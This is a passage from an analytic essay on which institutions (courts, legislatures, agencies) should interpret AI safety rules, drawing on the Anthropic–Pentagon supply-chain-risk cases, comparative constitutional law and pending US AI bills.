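- On March 17 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later his second statement dealt only with the risk that it might tamper with future versions.
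- Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law for compelling companies that are essential to national defence. The day after it, Michael, who had called Anthropic "hostile" in the memo, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
- The statute required a written finding that nothing less intrusive would work. Hegseth signed one, but the record contained no discussion of any alternative, such as simply not buying Claude.

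The government also conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. Lin accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security, but she found no articulable reason to expect sabotage. She concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. In an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when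 needed.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin's covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law with a longer definition that includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority read "manipulate" to require no bad motive, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limited it to deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress hadn't meant to reach a supplier that openly enforces its contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),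 an unsigned blog post, reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of her narrower statute.

The two courts disagreed about motive, although they used much the same timeline. Katsas noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Hegseth raised that possibility only after the quarrel became public.

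Amodei rejected the contract term and criticised the government's position in the same statement, so timing alone can't show which one the government was reacting to. The judges had to rely on other evidence. Lin gave weight to the memo's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and to Trump's description of a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Katsas thought that heated rhetoric like Hegseth's was rarely a sound basis for judging official acts. They also differed on the burden of proof. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Katsas instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the designation.

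They also differed about milder measures. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the Pentagon could just decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority answered that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. That answer is reasonable if Claude is a security risk, but if the risk is a pretext, it would excuse a ban of any scope.

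Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes the best argument against Lin's approach. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, written before either ruling, that courts must learn to separate real security judgements from pretexts. The two positions are compatible, since a judge can respect the Pentagon's need for reliable suppliers and still ask whether it acted for that reason.

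Anthropic remained excluded in November. Michael had said in September that the company was still a designated risk despite Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal that ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

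Trump appointed Katsas and the judge who joined him, and Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee, according to Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026), so party doesn't explain every vote.

### The case for constitutional courts

Supporters of using constitutional courts to protect a safety floor cite the judges' long tenure. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single twelve-year term, so they outlast most governments and can't seek reappointment. The judges also publish their reasons, so critics can check whether a judge who rejects one party's exaggerated safety claim accepts a similar claim from another party.

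Tom Ginsburg, a law professor, explains why politicians would create such a court at all. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), he describes judicial review as insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants somewhere to challenge the winners. Suppose controlling the floor's interpreter is worth *g* to a party in power, while having its opponents control it costs the party *l*. If the party expects to govern a fraction *q* of the time, it should prefer a neutral court whenever

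(1 − *q*)*l* > *qg*

If losing control hurts a party three times as much as having it helps, any party that expects to govern less than three-quarters of the time is better off with a neutral court.

Ginsburg compared three Asian democracies. South Korea's constitution-makers in 1987 came from evenly matched factions and created a strong court, whereas Taiwan's dominant party had long kept its court weak. In 2014 he and Mila Versteeg studied 204 countries and found that competitive domestic politics helped explain when countries adopted constitutional review. This is encouraging for safety floors in countries where power changes hands often. But the theory mainly explains why parties create strong courts as protection in case they lose power, and a party that no longer expects to lose has little reason to keep that protection.

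A court also needs a rule about which decisions to leave to others. Germany's constitutional court gave one in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision. A farmer had sued over a fast breeder reactor, a type that runs on plutonium, planned near his land. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 didn't mention breeders and required only the precautions necessary according to "the state of science and technology". A lower court asked whether the legislature should have made the decision about breeders itself.

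The constitutional court held that the legislature must make the fundamental decisions, especially those that affect basic rights. The legislature had already made one such decision, whether to allow nuclear power, and could leave the details to the executive, which was better able to keep up with new knowledge. The judges defended the law's vague wording because fixed technical rules would soon fall behind that knowledge and protect people badly. If science required a precaution that engineers couldn't yet provide, officials had to refuse the licence. The legislature also had to reconsider its decision if later developments undermined it.

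The judges refused to require zero risk because that would forbid most technology. Citizens had to accept dangers so unlikely that "practical reason" could dismiss them. Politicians later decided this reactor's fate. The state government withheld its operating permit, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

Under *Kalkar*, the legislature would choose the harm a safety floor covers and the general level of protection, and a regulator would update the tests and the list of dangerous techniques. In case C, the regulator could compare systems that automate AI research to the breeder reactor and treat them as a new technology under an old ban. An opponent could reply that automating research changes society so much that the legislature must decide again. Cases A and B are easier because restricting political speech affects a basic right, and a legislature that banned mass-casualty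 risks hasn't decided to restrict that speech.

German law also offers some help against partisan contraction. The constitution obliges the state to protect life, so citizens can sue when a government does too little. But judges intervene only when protection is plainly inadequate, so they would usually not stop a government that quietly raised *t*. American courts recognise no comparable general duty.

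### When a party captures the court

Hungary shows how quickly the insurance can fail. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. It dropped a rule that had given opposition parties a say in nominating judges to the Constitutional Court. It then barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws and enlarged it from eleven judges to fifteen. In 2013 it removed the legal force of rulings made before the new constitution and barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. By then, Fidesz had chosen a majority of the judges.

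Before the 2015 election, Poland's outgoing parliament elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, including two for seats that weren't yet vacant and weren't its to fill. The new Law and Justice majority, which lacked a supermajority, replaced all five, and the president swore in its choices. The tribunal ruled that three of the original elections were valid, but Law and Justice ignored the ruling. The government also refused to publish some rulings it disliked. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of the disputed judges wasn't a lawful tribunal.

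Polish constitutional judges serve nine-year terms, but long terms didn't prevent this. How judges are chosen matters at least as much as how long they serve. Poland's parliament elects its constitutional judges by simple majority, while Germany's two legislative chambers each choose half of theirs by a two-thirds vote. If amending a safety floor takes two-thirds but electing the judges who interpret it takes only a simple majority, a party with a simple majority can eventually change the floor by filling seats as they open.

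Germany gave its constitutional court more protection in December 2024 by writing the court's size and the judges' single twelve-year term into the constitution. The two-thirds election rule stayed in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could repeal. The rule can also block appointments. In July 2025 the governing parties couldn't gather the votes for one nominee, partly because conservatives objected to her views on abortion, and she withdrew.

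A government can also disable a court by blocking appointments to it. The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body under presidents of both parties, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. A country that loses a food-safety case can still appeal, but the body cannot hear it.

### What judges find difficult

Even independent judges often depend on experts to explain the science. WTO panels consult scientists, but in a later round of the hormones dispute the Appellate Body faulted a panel for choosing two who had helped write the assessments Europe was contesting. Judges can also accept the same technical facts and draw opposite conclusions. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model and that the Pentagon tested each new version, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trained each new version and that the Pentagon would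 need updates. Better technical advice wouldn't have settled which of these points mattered more.

Courts are often slow, too. Half of Texas's abortion clinics had closed before the Supreme Court struck down the rules. The Australian tribunal took more than a year to cancel an order about a single post, and by then few people were probably still reading it. AI companies can replace a model several times in that time. Judges can act faster by granting temporary relief, as Lin did within a month of Hegseth's announcement. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict.

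Courts' deference on national security is the most serious weakness for an AI floor, since most of the dangers the floor covers can be described as security threats. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, 5–4, although Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign. The majority asked little more than whether the policy had a plausible link to security. The government in case A could try the same approach by calling election lies a foreign influence operation. If judges then asked only for a plausible link instead of evidence, they would accept a reading of the floor that they would otherwise have rejected.

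Judges have good reasons to be cautious about rejecting a safety claim, because they lack intelligence sources and a mistake could kill people. But officials can exploit that caution. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Nearly forty years later, a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave, after researchers found that the government had withheld reports contradicting the army's claims. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring officials to show a judge all the evidence behind a safety determination, including any contrary reports, in private where necessary. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that judges have no better claim than elected representatives to settle disputes about rights, and his objection would apply even if the judge had seen all the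 evidence.

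## Legislatures as interpreters of their own safety rules

Waldron's objection comes from *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), which argues against letting judges refuse to apply laws they think violate rights. He wasn't writing about safety, but his reasoning applies quite well to the choice of *t*, the acceptable level of risk. If he is right, an elected legislature should make that choice and keep the power to revise it.

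### Waldron's argument, applied to safety

Waldron assumes four things about a society:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, including a legislature that all adults can vote for.
2. Its courts also work reasonably well, but the judges don't represent voters.
3. Most people and most officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
4. They still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights require.

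One way to choose who should settle disagreements about rights is to ask which institution reaches better answers. Waldron thinks neither courts nor legislatures clearly do. Judges don't have to worry about re-election, but they spend much of their effort on texts and precedents instead of the moral question. He found that British MPs discussed the ethics of abortion more fully in the 1960s than the US Supreme Court did in *Roe v. Wade*. People who disagree about rights will also disagree about which answers are better.

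The other way is to ask who is entitled to decide. Elections give each citizen a roughly equal say. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, so a citizen who loses 5–4 can ask why those five votes should outweigh the votes of elected representatives. Waldron sees no good reply unless judges reach better answers.

The same argument applies to safety. Nearly everyone wants to avoid mass deaths, but people disagree in good faith about how much risk to accept for faster medical research. Neither judges nor virologists have a special right to choose for everyone else, so a vote among equals looks like the fairest method.

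Like the democratic case for letting presidents dismiss regulators, the argument doesn't extend to *p*, the probability of harm. It is also weaker for *H*, the set of harms the text covers, because an earlier legislature wrote the text and a later one has no special insight into its meaning.

Waldron's own conditions also limit how far his argument applies here. He assumes a society with a legislature in good working order, and many Americans would say that Congress fails this test. He also distinguishes the people who vote on a question from the people whose interests are at stake, and admits that majority rule is most worrying when the people who lose the vote are also the ones harmed. A pandemic that began with an American AI model would kill many people who can't vote in American elections, including children and foreigners, though American judges don't represent those people either.

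The law professor Richard Fallon replied to Waldron in 2008 that if failing to protect a right is worse than protecting it too much, it makes sense to let both the legislature and the courts protect it, even if judges are no wiser than legislators. A supporter of safety floors could make the same argument about catastrophic risk. But blocking a safe model also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from its research, and a government that stretches a floor to cover political speech violates rights.

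### The majority as judge of its own limits

A legislature gains no new power by interpreting an ordinary statute loosely, because it could amend the statute instead. A safety floor is different because it exists to restrain the current majority. Suppose a legislature needs a two-thirds vote to amend a ban on mass-casualty risks but only a simple majority to declare what the ban means. A party with 51% of the seats could then get around the two-thirds requirement by declaring that no model on the market poses an "unreasonable" risk.

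Senators have done something similar with their own rules. The US Senate normally needs 60 votes to end a debate, and two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to the rules. In November 2013, Democrats wanted to confirm judges and officials with fewer than 60 votes, so they voted 52–48 to interpret the 60-vote rule as requiring only a simple majority for most nominations, and left its text unchanged. In 2017, Republicans used the same method to extend that interpretation to Supreme Court nominees, again without changing the text.

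The Supreme Court has refused to let Congress redefine constitutional rights by statute. In 1990 the justices narrowed the Constitution's protection of religious practice, and three years later Congress passed a law, almost unanimously, to restore the broader protection. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court held that Congress couldn't impose the law on the states. It reasoned that if legislators could change the Constitution's meaning by statute, they could in effect amend it by an ordinary vote. The Court would presumably also stop Congress from redefining a safety floor written into the Constitution. Congress could still change a floor set by federal statute, since American lawyers generally accept that one Congress can't stop a later one from repealing its statutes by simple majority.

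Waldron responds to the objection that nobody should judge their own case by pointing out that some institution must always have the last word. He adds that whichever institution has it, including the Supreme Court, will be ruling on the limits of its own power. But the Court usually gains less from a loose reading of a safety rule than the party whose policies the rule forbids, so its conflict of interest is less serious.

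Waldron's other answer is to attack entrenchment itself. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he imagines a woman, Bridget, who is torn over her religious beliefs. She decides in favour of faith, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Later she has new doubts and asks for the key back. Waldron thinks the friend would be wrong to refuse, because Bridget has changed her mind about a hard question, unlike a drunk asking for their car keys. An electorate that now accepts more AI risk than it did ten years ago may be in her position. Supporters of safety floors have to reply that at least some changes of mind are more like the drunk's, for example when a government faces an election and a profitable model is ready for release.

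### Ways to keep control of a rule's meaning

Legislators can define their terms so precisely that little is left to interpret. Congress did this in 1958 with the Delaney Clause, which bars food additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. In effect, the clause set *t* at zero, as OSHA later tried to do for benzene, but with the authority of a statute. Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960. When the FDA tried to allow a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion, a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the wording allowed no exception.

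The Delaney Clause's zero-risk rule for carcinogens in food was very hard to reinterpret for political reasons, but it was also hard to update as science improved. As chemists learned to detect much smaller traces of carcinogens, the rule came to cover risks that nobody could have measured in 1958. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996, when it replaced zero risk with "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for them. It left the rule for dyes in place, and the FDA used that rule in January 2025 to ban Red No. 3.

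Lawmakers can also correct a definition before it causes trouble. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June 2026 federal draft dropped the state laws' requirement that a catastrophe come from a single incident. The draft's wording would more easily cover a model that cheated a million people in separate incidents.

A scheduled review requires someone to reconsider a rule on a fixed date, but the rule stays in force if nobody acts. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the European Commission to assess each year whether its lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need amendment. A sunset clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban expire in 2004.

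A sunset clause can end a safety rule that nearly everyone wants to keep. A federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. A sunset would largely defeat the purpose of a safety floor, because a party that disliked the floor would only have to wait for it to expire.

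Legislators who have delegated rule-making to an agency may also want to cancel particular rules. Congress used to do this through the legislative veto, which let one or both of its houses reverse an official's decision without the president's signature. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the practice. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to stay because deportation would cause extreme hardship. The House of Representatives reversed that decision for him and five others, without a debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White objected that nearly 200 statutes contained such vetoes and that Congress needed them to supervise the agencies it had created.

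Under *Chadha*, Congress can't give a committee, or even the whole Senate, the power to overrule a regulator's decision that a model is safe. Legislatures elsewhere have more freedom. In the EU, either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the European Commission's changes to the AI Act's technical thresholds for powerful models.

Since 1996 the Congressional Review Act has provided a substitute that satisfies *Chadha*. Both houses can cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate, if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. The agency then can't issue a rule in "substantially the same form" without a new law. Presidents rarely sign resolutions cancelling their own officials' rules, so Congress mostly uses the act just after the White House changes parties. Congress cancelled 20 rules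 under the act before 2025.

The Congressional Review Act makes it easier for Congress to shrink a federal AI safety floor than to update it. If a regulator extended the floor to a new danger just before an election, the next Congress could cancel the extension by simple majority and also prevent a similar one. But Congress couldn't use the act to make a passive regulator issue a rule. The act's limits also do little to restrain a determined majority. In May 2025 the Senate used the act against federal permissions for California's vehicle emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, had concluded that the permissions weren't rules under the act.

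### How often Congress overrides the courts

When judges misread a statute, Congress can pass a clearer one. In 1999 and 2002, for example, the Supreme Court interpreted "disability" so narrowly that many people with serious conditions lost the protection of the Americans with Disabilities Act. In 2008, nine years after the first ruling, Congress restored the broader meaning with large majorities from both parties.

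Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge (2014) counted 275 Supreme Court readings of statutes that Congress overrode between 1967 and 2011. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998. Richard Hasen (2013) used a different method and found that the decline began earlier. By his count, the average fell from about twelve overrides per two-year Congress between 1975 and 1990 to fewer than three between 2001 and 2012. He attributed the decline to polarisation. Members of both parties used to cooperate on overrides, but later overrides were more likely when one party controlled the government.

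The two studies disagree about the 1990s but agree that overrides had become rare by the 2000s. Neither proves that Congress wanted to override more rulings and couldn't, since legislators may have liked some of them. A party that likes a court's narrow reading of a safety law can now usually protect it by blocking any bill to override it. After *Loper Bright*, judges also interpret more of these laws themselves.

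### What legislators know about the technology

Congress once had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which was founded in 1972 and wrote about 750 reports on subjects ranging from missile defence to genetic engineering. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans oversaw it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office stayed neutral because it had to serve committees and members from both parties, whereas experts who work for a president have only one boss to please. If he is right, a legislature may be a better place for AI evaluators than the executive branch.

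Despite the office's neutrality, a new Republican majority in 1995 cut off its funding, which was only about $22 million a year. Some Republicans had complained that its reports were slow or leaned to the left. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

Congress has regained some of this capacity. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, and the National Academy of Public Administration recommended that year that Congress strengthen existing offices rather than revive the Office of Technology Assessment. A survey published by the Congressional Management Foundation in 2017 found that among senior staff, who advise members directly, 83% thought it very important for staff to have the knowledge and skills to support members, but only 15% were very satisfied that they did.

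House Speaker Mike Johnson acknowledged in September 2026 that Congress was "not the expert on this subject" because its members don't work inside the leading AI labs (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He had also said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot.

Legislators who lack experts often rely on drafts from interested companies. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill would make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the bill. Critics in advocacy groups caught this problem, but they might not notice a technical definition buried in a long bill.

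### California's yearly updates

California's SB 53 is designed to combine outside expertise with legislative control. Each year the state's Department of Technology must assess new evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider federal and international thresholds, consult academics, companies and others, and ask whether a developer could tell in advance that the law would apply. It then reports to the legislature, which can enact the recommended changes or ignore them.

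An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given officials more power. It would have let a state agency update the computing threshold by regulation and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, no official can change which models the law covers, so a governor can't use the department to quietly narrow the law. But the governor can influence the department's recommendations and veto any resulting bill.

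The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so the procedure has no track record yet, but it is likely to be slow. If a developer released a very dangerous model in February 2027 that was built with less computing power than the law's threshold, the department might not recommend a change until the end of that year. The legislature could pass a bill in August 2028, and the new definition would normally take effect on January 1, 2029, almost two years after the release. An urgent bill could take effect immediately but would need a two-thirds vote.

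Because the department's advice doesn't cover the term "catastrophic risk", legislators will need to get suggestions about new dangers elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected. They already think California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, the danger in case C. Legislators could use incident reports and published safety frameworks to judge whether that danger is growing, but the yearly procedure doesn't make anyone responsible for suggesting new harms to cover.

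### Thune, Trump and the federal stalemate

Republican leaders disagreed in September 2026 about whether Congress should set any limits on AI. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the same day, John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, said, "Congress has a job to do." He wanted a "light touch" but thought guardrails for the most advanced models made sense.

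Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He had a point, since his commerce secretary had effectively shut down two Anthropic models in June. But a safety floor that depends on the president's judgement can change when a new president takes office or the current one reconsiders.

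Congress didn't resolve the dispute. By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Legislators can write bills faster than they pass them. The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

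Advocates also disagree about which legislature should act. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, should act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed, and insisted that the government, not companies, set them.

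### Who would decide under the new federal bills

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Democratic senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Lori Trahan, another Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They divide the decision differently:

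| Bill | Who defines unacceptable risk | Who tests models | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, through binding safety standards | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The government, when it grants or refuses a licence | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Nobody sets a binding federal safety standard | Independent verifiers | The government |

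None of the three would make Congress the interpreter in practice. Legislators would set up the process and leave most of the choice of *t* to officials the president can dismiss. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan (2026) summarised it, gave rule-making power to an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary. Trahan defends using the Commerce Department because the public could see its work, unlike that of the security agencies, but the department was secretive about its AI testing in 2026, which makes her argument less reassuring.

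The SAFE draft's timing gives the secretary more discretion. Emergency powers to halt models would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, so the secretary could probably stop a model before there was a published standard for judging it. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors describe this authority as a targeted power for "serious and immediate" dangers and promise due process.

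Judges would probably review a block. A rival Senate draft by Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would let companies challenge one in federal court, according to Stan. Even if a bill doesn't mention court review, the Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company sue over an agency's final decision. Court review would help against partisan expansion but much less against contraction, because a secretary who never blocks anything may never make a decision that anyone can challenge. Licensing has an advantage here because officials must approve each model, so even a lax regulator leaves a record of approvals.

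Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will hold far fewer than two-thirds of the seats, and the SAFE draft has only one Republican sponsor.

### Cases A, B and C in a legislature

Suppose the legislature has the final say on what a ban on mass-casualty risks covers. If a simple majority is enough, the party in power can declare without evidence that election misinformation counts, as in case A. If the other party wins the next election, it can reverse that declaration and declare that ideologically biased models count, as in case B. American judges might strike down both declarations under the First Amendment, but nothing in the floor itself would stop either party. A majority could also deal with case C, the automation of AI research, within weeks and undo its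 decision just as quickly.

Every declaration of what a safety rule means would require a public vote, so voters could at least see which legislators had narrowed the rule. This would make narrowing easier to catch, provided that legislators have to vote at all.

A two-thirds requirement would block A and B in a closely divided legislature because each would need votes from the party it targets. No party has held two-thirds of both houses of Congress since 1967. The protection is much weaker where one party dominates. In California's 2025–26 session, Democrats held three-quarters of the seats in each house, so they could have passed A without Republican votes and blocked B.

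C would be difficult under the same rule even with good evidence. Thirty-four senators could block it out of honest doubt, loyalty to a president who calls the danger a hoax, or gratitude for AI companies' donations. A supermajority rule also makes it hard to correct anyone else's mistakes. If a regulator or court reads the floor too narrowly, 34 senators can keep that reading in place by doing nothing.

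Drafters might try to solve this with a rule like the one in California's privacy law, under which legislators can strengthen protection by simple majority but can't weaken it. C would then pass more easily, but so would A and B, because their supporters would also describe them as stronger protection. To exclude A and B, the rule would have to allow only amendments that add new routes to the harm already in the text, and someone other than the majority would have to check that those routes were real.

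## How often each interpreter changes its reading when power changes hands

The White House changed parties after six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024, or about once every six years. At that rate, an American safety floor adopted today would face five such changes by the mid-2050s, and each would give the incoming party a chance to ask for a new reading. Its chances of getting one depend on how quickly it can replace the interpreter's members and how closely the new members follow their predecessors' decisions.

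### Consistency across questions and over time

Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, modelled a legislator who must leave parts of a law vague and choose whether an agency or the courts will fill them in. He starts from a rough generalisation. Agencies answer to one president, so their readings at any given time tend to lean the same way on every question, but change when the president does. Judges usually follow precedent, so their readings last, but different judges decide different questions and lean in different directions.

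The evidence for this contrast is fairly thin. Stephenson cites William Eskridge's count that the Supreme Court overturned 50 of its own readings of statutes between 1961 and 1987, slightly fewer than two a year. In 1995 alone, federal appeals courts decided 24 cases about readings that agencies had revised. These figures come from different levels of court, and Stephenson admits that he knew of no conclusive data. Bressman and Stack later found that agencies rarely reversed readings upheld under *Chevron*, which suggests that the contrast may be weaker than he assumed.

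His legislator is risk-averse: she would accept a slightly worse average result to avoid a very bad one. To simplify the model, suppose a law raises *n* equally important questions and stays in force for *k* governments, and each reading is a gamble with variance *V* (a measure of how widely the results spread). With an agency, one gamble per government settles all *n* questions together, so the variance of the total result is *n*²*kV*. With a court, one gamble per question lasts through all *k* governments, so the variance is *nk*²*V*. If the average result is the same, the agency is the safer choice when *k* is greater than *n*, and the court when *n* is greater than *k*.

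The full model gives less weight to distant years and minor questions, but its advice is similar. The legislator should lean towards an agency when a law raises a few questions that will matter for a long time, and towards courts when it raises many short-lived ones. Stephenson also counts inconsistency itself as a harm. If companies must make large investments that they can't undo, they need a reading that lasts, which favours courts. If many separate decisions have to fit together, agencies do better. Courts also become more attractive as the parties move apart, if judges polarise less than politicians.

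For a mass-casualty floor, the model's initial advice to choose an agency depends on the assumption that good years make up for bad ones. That assumption suits a floor badly, because four strict years can't undo a pandemic that began in four lax ones. The model points to an agency because such a floor raises few questions about which harms it covers and its drafters want it to last. But suppose, for illustration, that any new reading has a 30% chance of being too lax, and that a lax reading carries a 10% chance of catastrophe under each government. Over five governments, the chance of catastrophe is 14% with an agency that chooses a new reading each time and about 12% with a court that chooses once, so the agency no longer has an advantage.

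A risk-averse drafter should therefore probably prefer that courts interpret *H*, the set of harms covered, because a floor whose list of harms changes with each election has failed at its main purpose. An agency is better for judging individual models, because rival companies need the same treatment and the evidence changes quickly.

The basic model also assumes that precedent is perfectly binding, that agencies are perfectly centralised, and that every question arises at the start, and it ignores judges' power to review agencies. No AI law can count on all its questions arising at the start. Stephenson relaxes the assumptions about precedent and centralisation, and notes that independent commissions should be steadier over time than agencies under the president. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can rarely offer that middle option.

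Vermeule (2006), in *The Delegation Lottery*, objected that legislators often can't tell who will interpret their laws, because statutes can be as vague about the interpreter as about the substance and judges keep changing the default rules. Later events support him. A vague safety law passed in 1990 would have left most of its gaps to an agency under *Chevron*, but since 2024 judges would fill many of them. Vermeule also called variance a "second-decimal" consideration compared with expertise and political control. That may be true of ordinary laws, but people who write a safety floor have more reason to care about variance because they are trying to limit how much protection varies between governments.

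The choice of interpreter may also affect how much a law leaves open to interpretation. According to *Legislating for Litigation*, legislators who rely on lawsuits to enforce a law have an incentive to write it in more detail. Stephenson takes a law's vagueness as given, so his comparison may leave out this benefit of choosing courts.

### Why a majority might want some insulation

In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials answer to voters through a president who can dismiss them. Stephenson had challenged this kind of argument in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (2008). He concluded that a majority of voters should want agencies to have some protection from the president, even if only the majority's wishes matter and officials have no special knowledge.

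His reason is that presidents may match the median voter on average even though each one is to the left or right of that voter. In one of his examples, the median voter wants the Justice Department to spend 3% of its enforcement budget on immigration cases. The department's staff would spend 2%, a Democratic president 1% and a Republican 5%, and each party wins half the time. With full presidential control, spending averages 3% but is always two points too high or too low. If the staff decide alone, it is always one point too low. If each president can move the department a third of the way from the staff's preference towards his own, spending is 3% under the Republican and about 1.7% under the Democrat, so the average miss is about 0.7 points.

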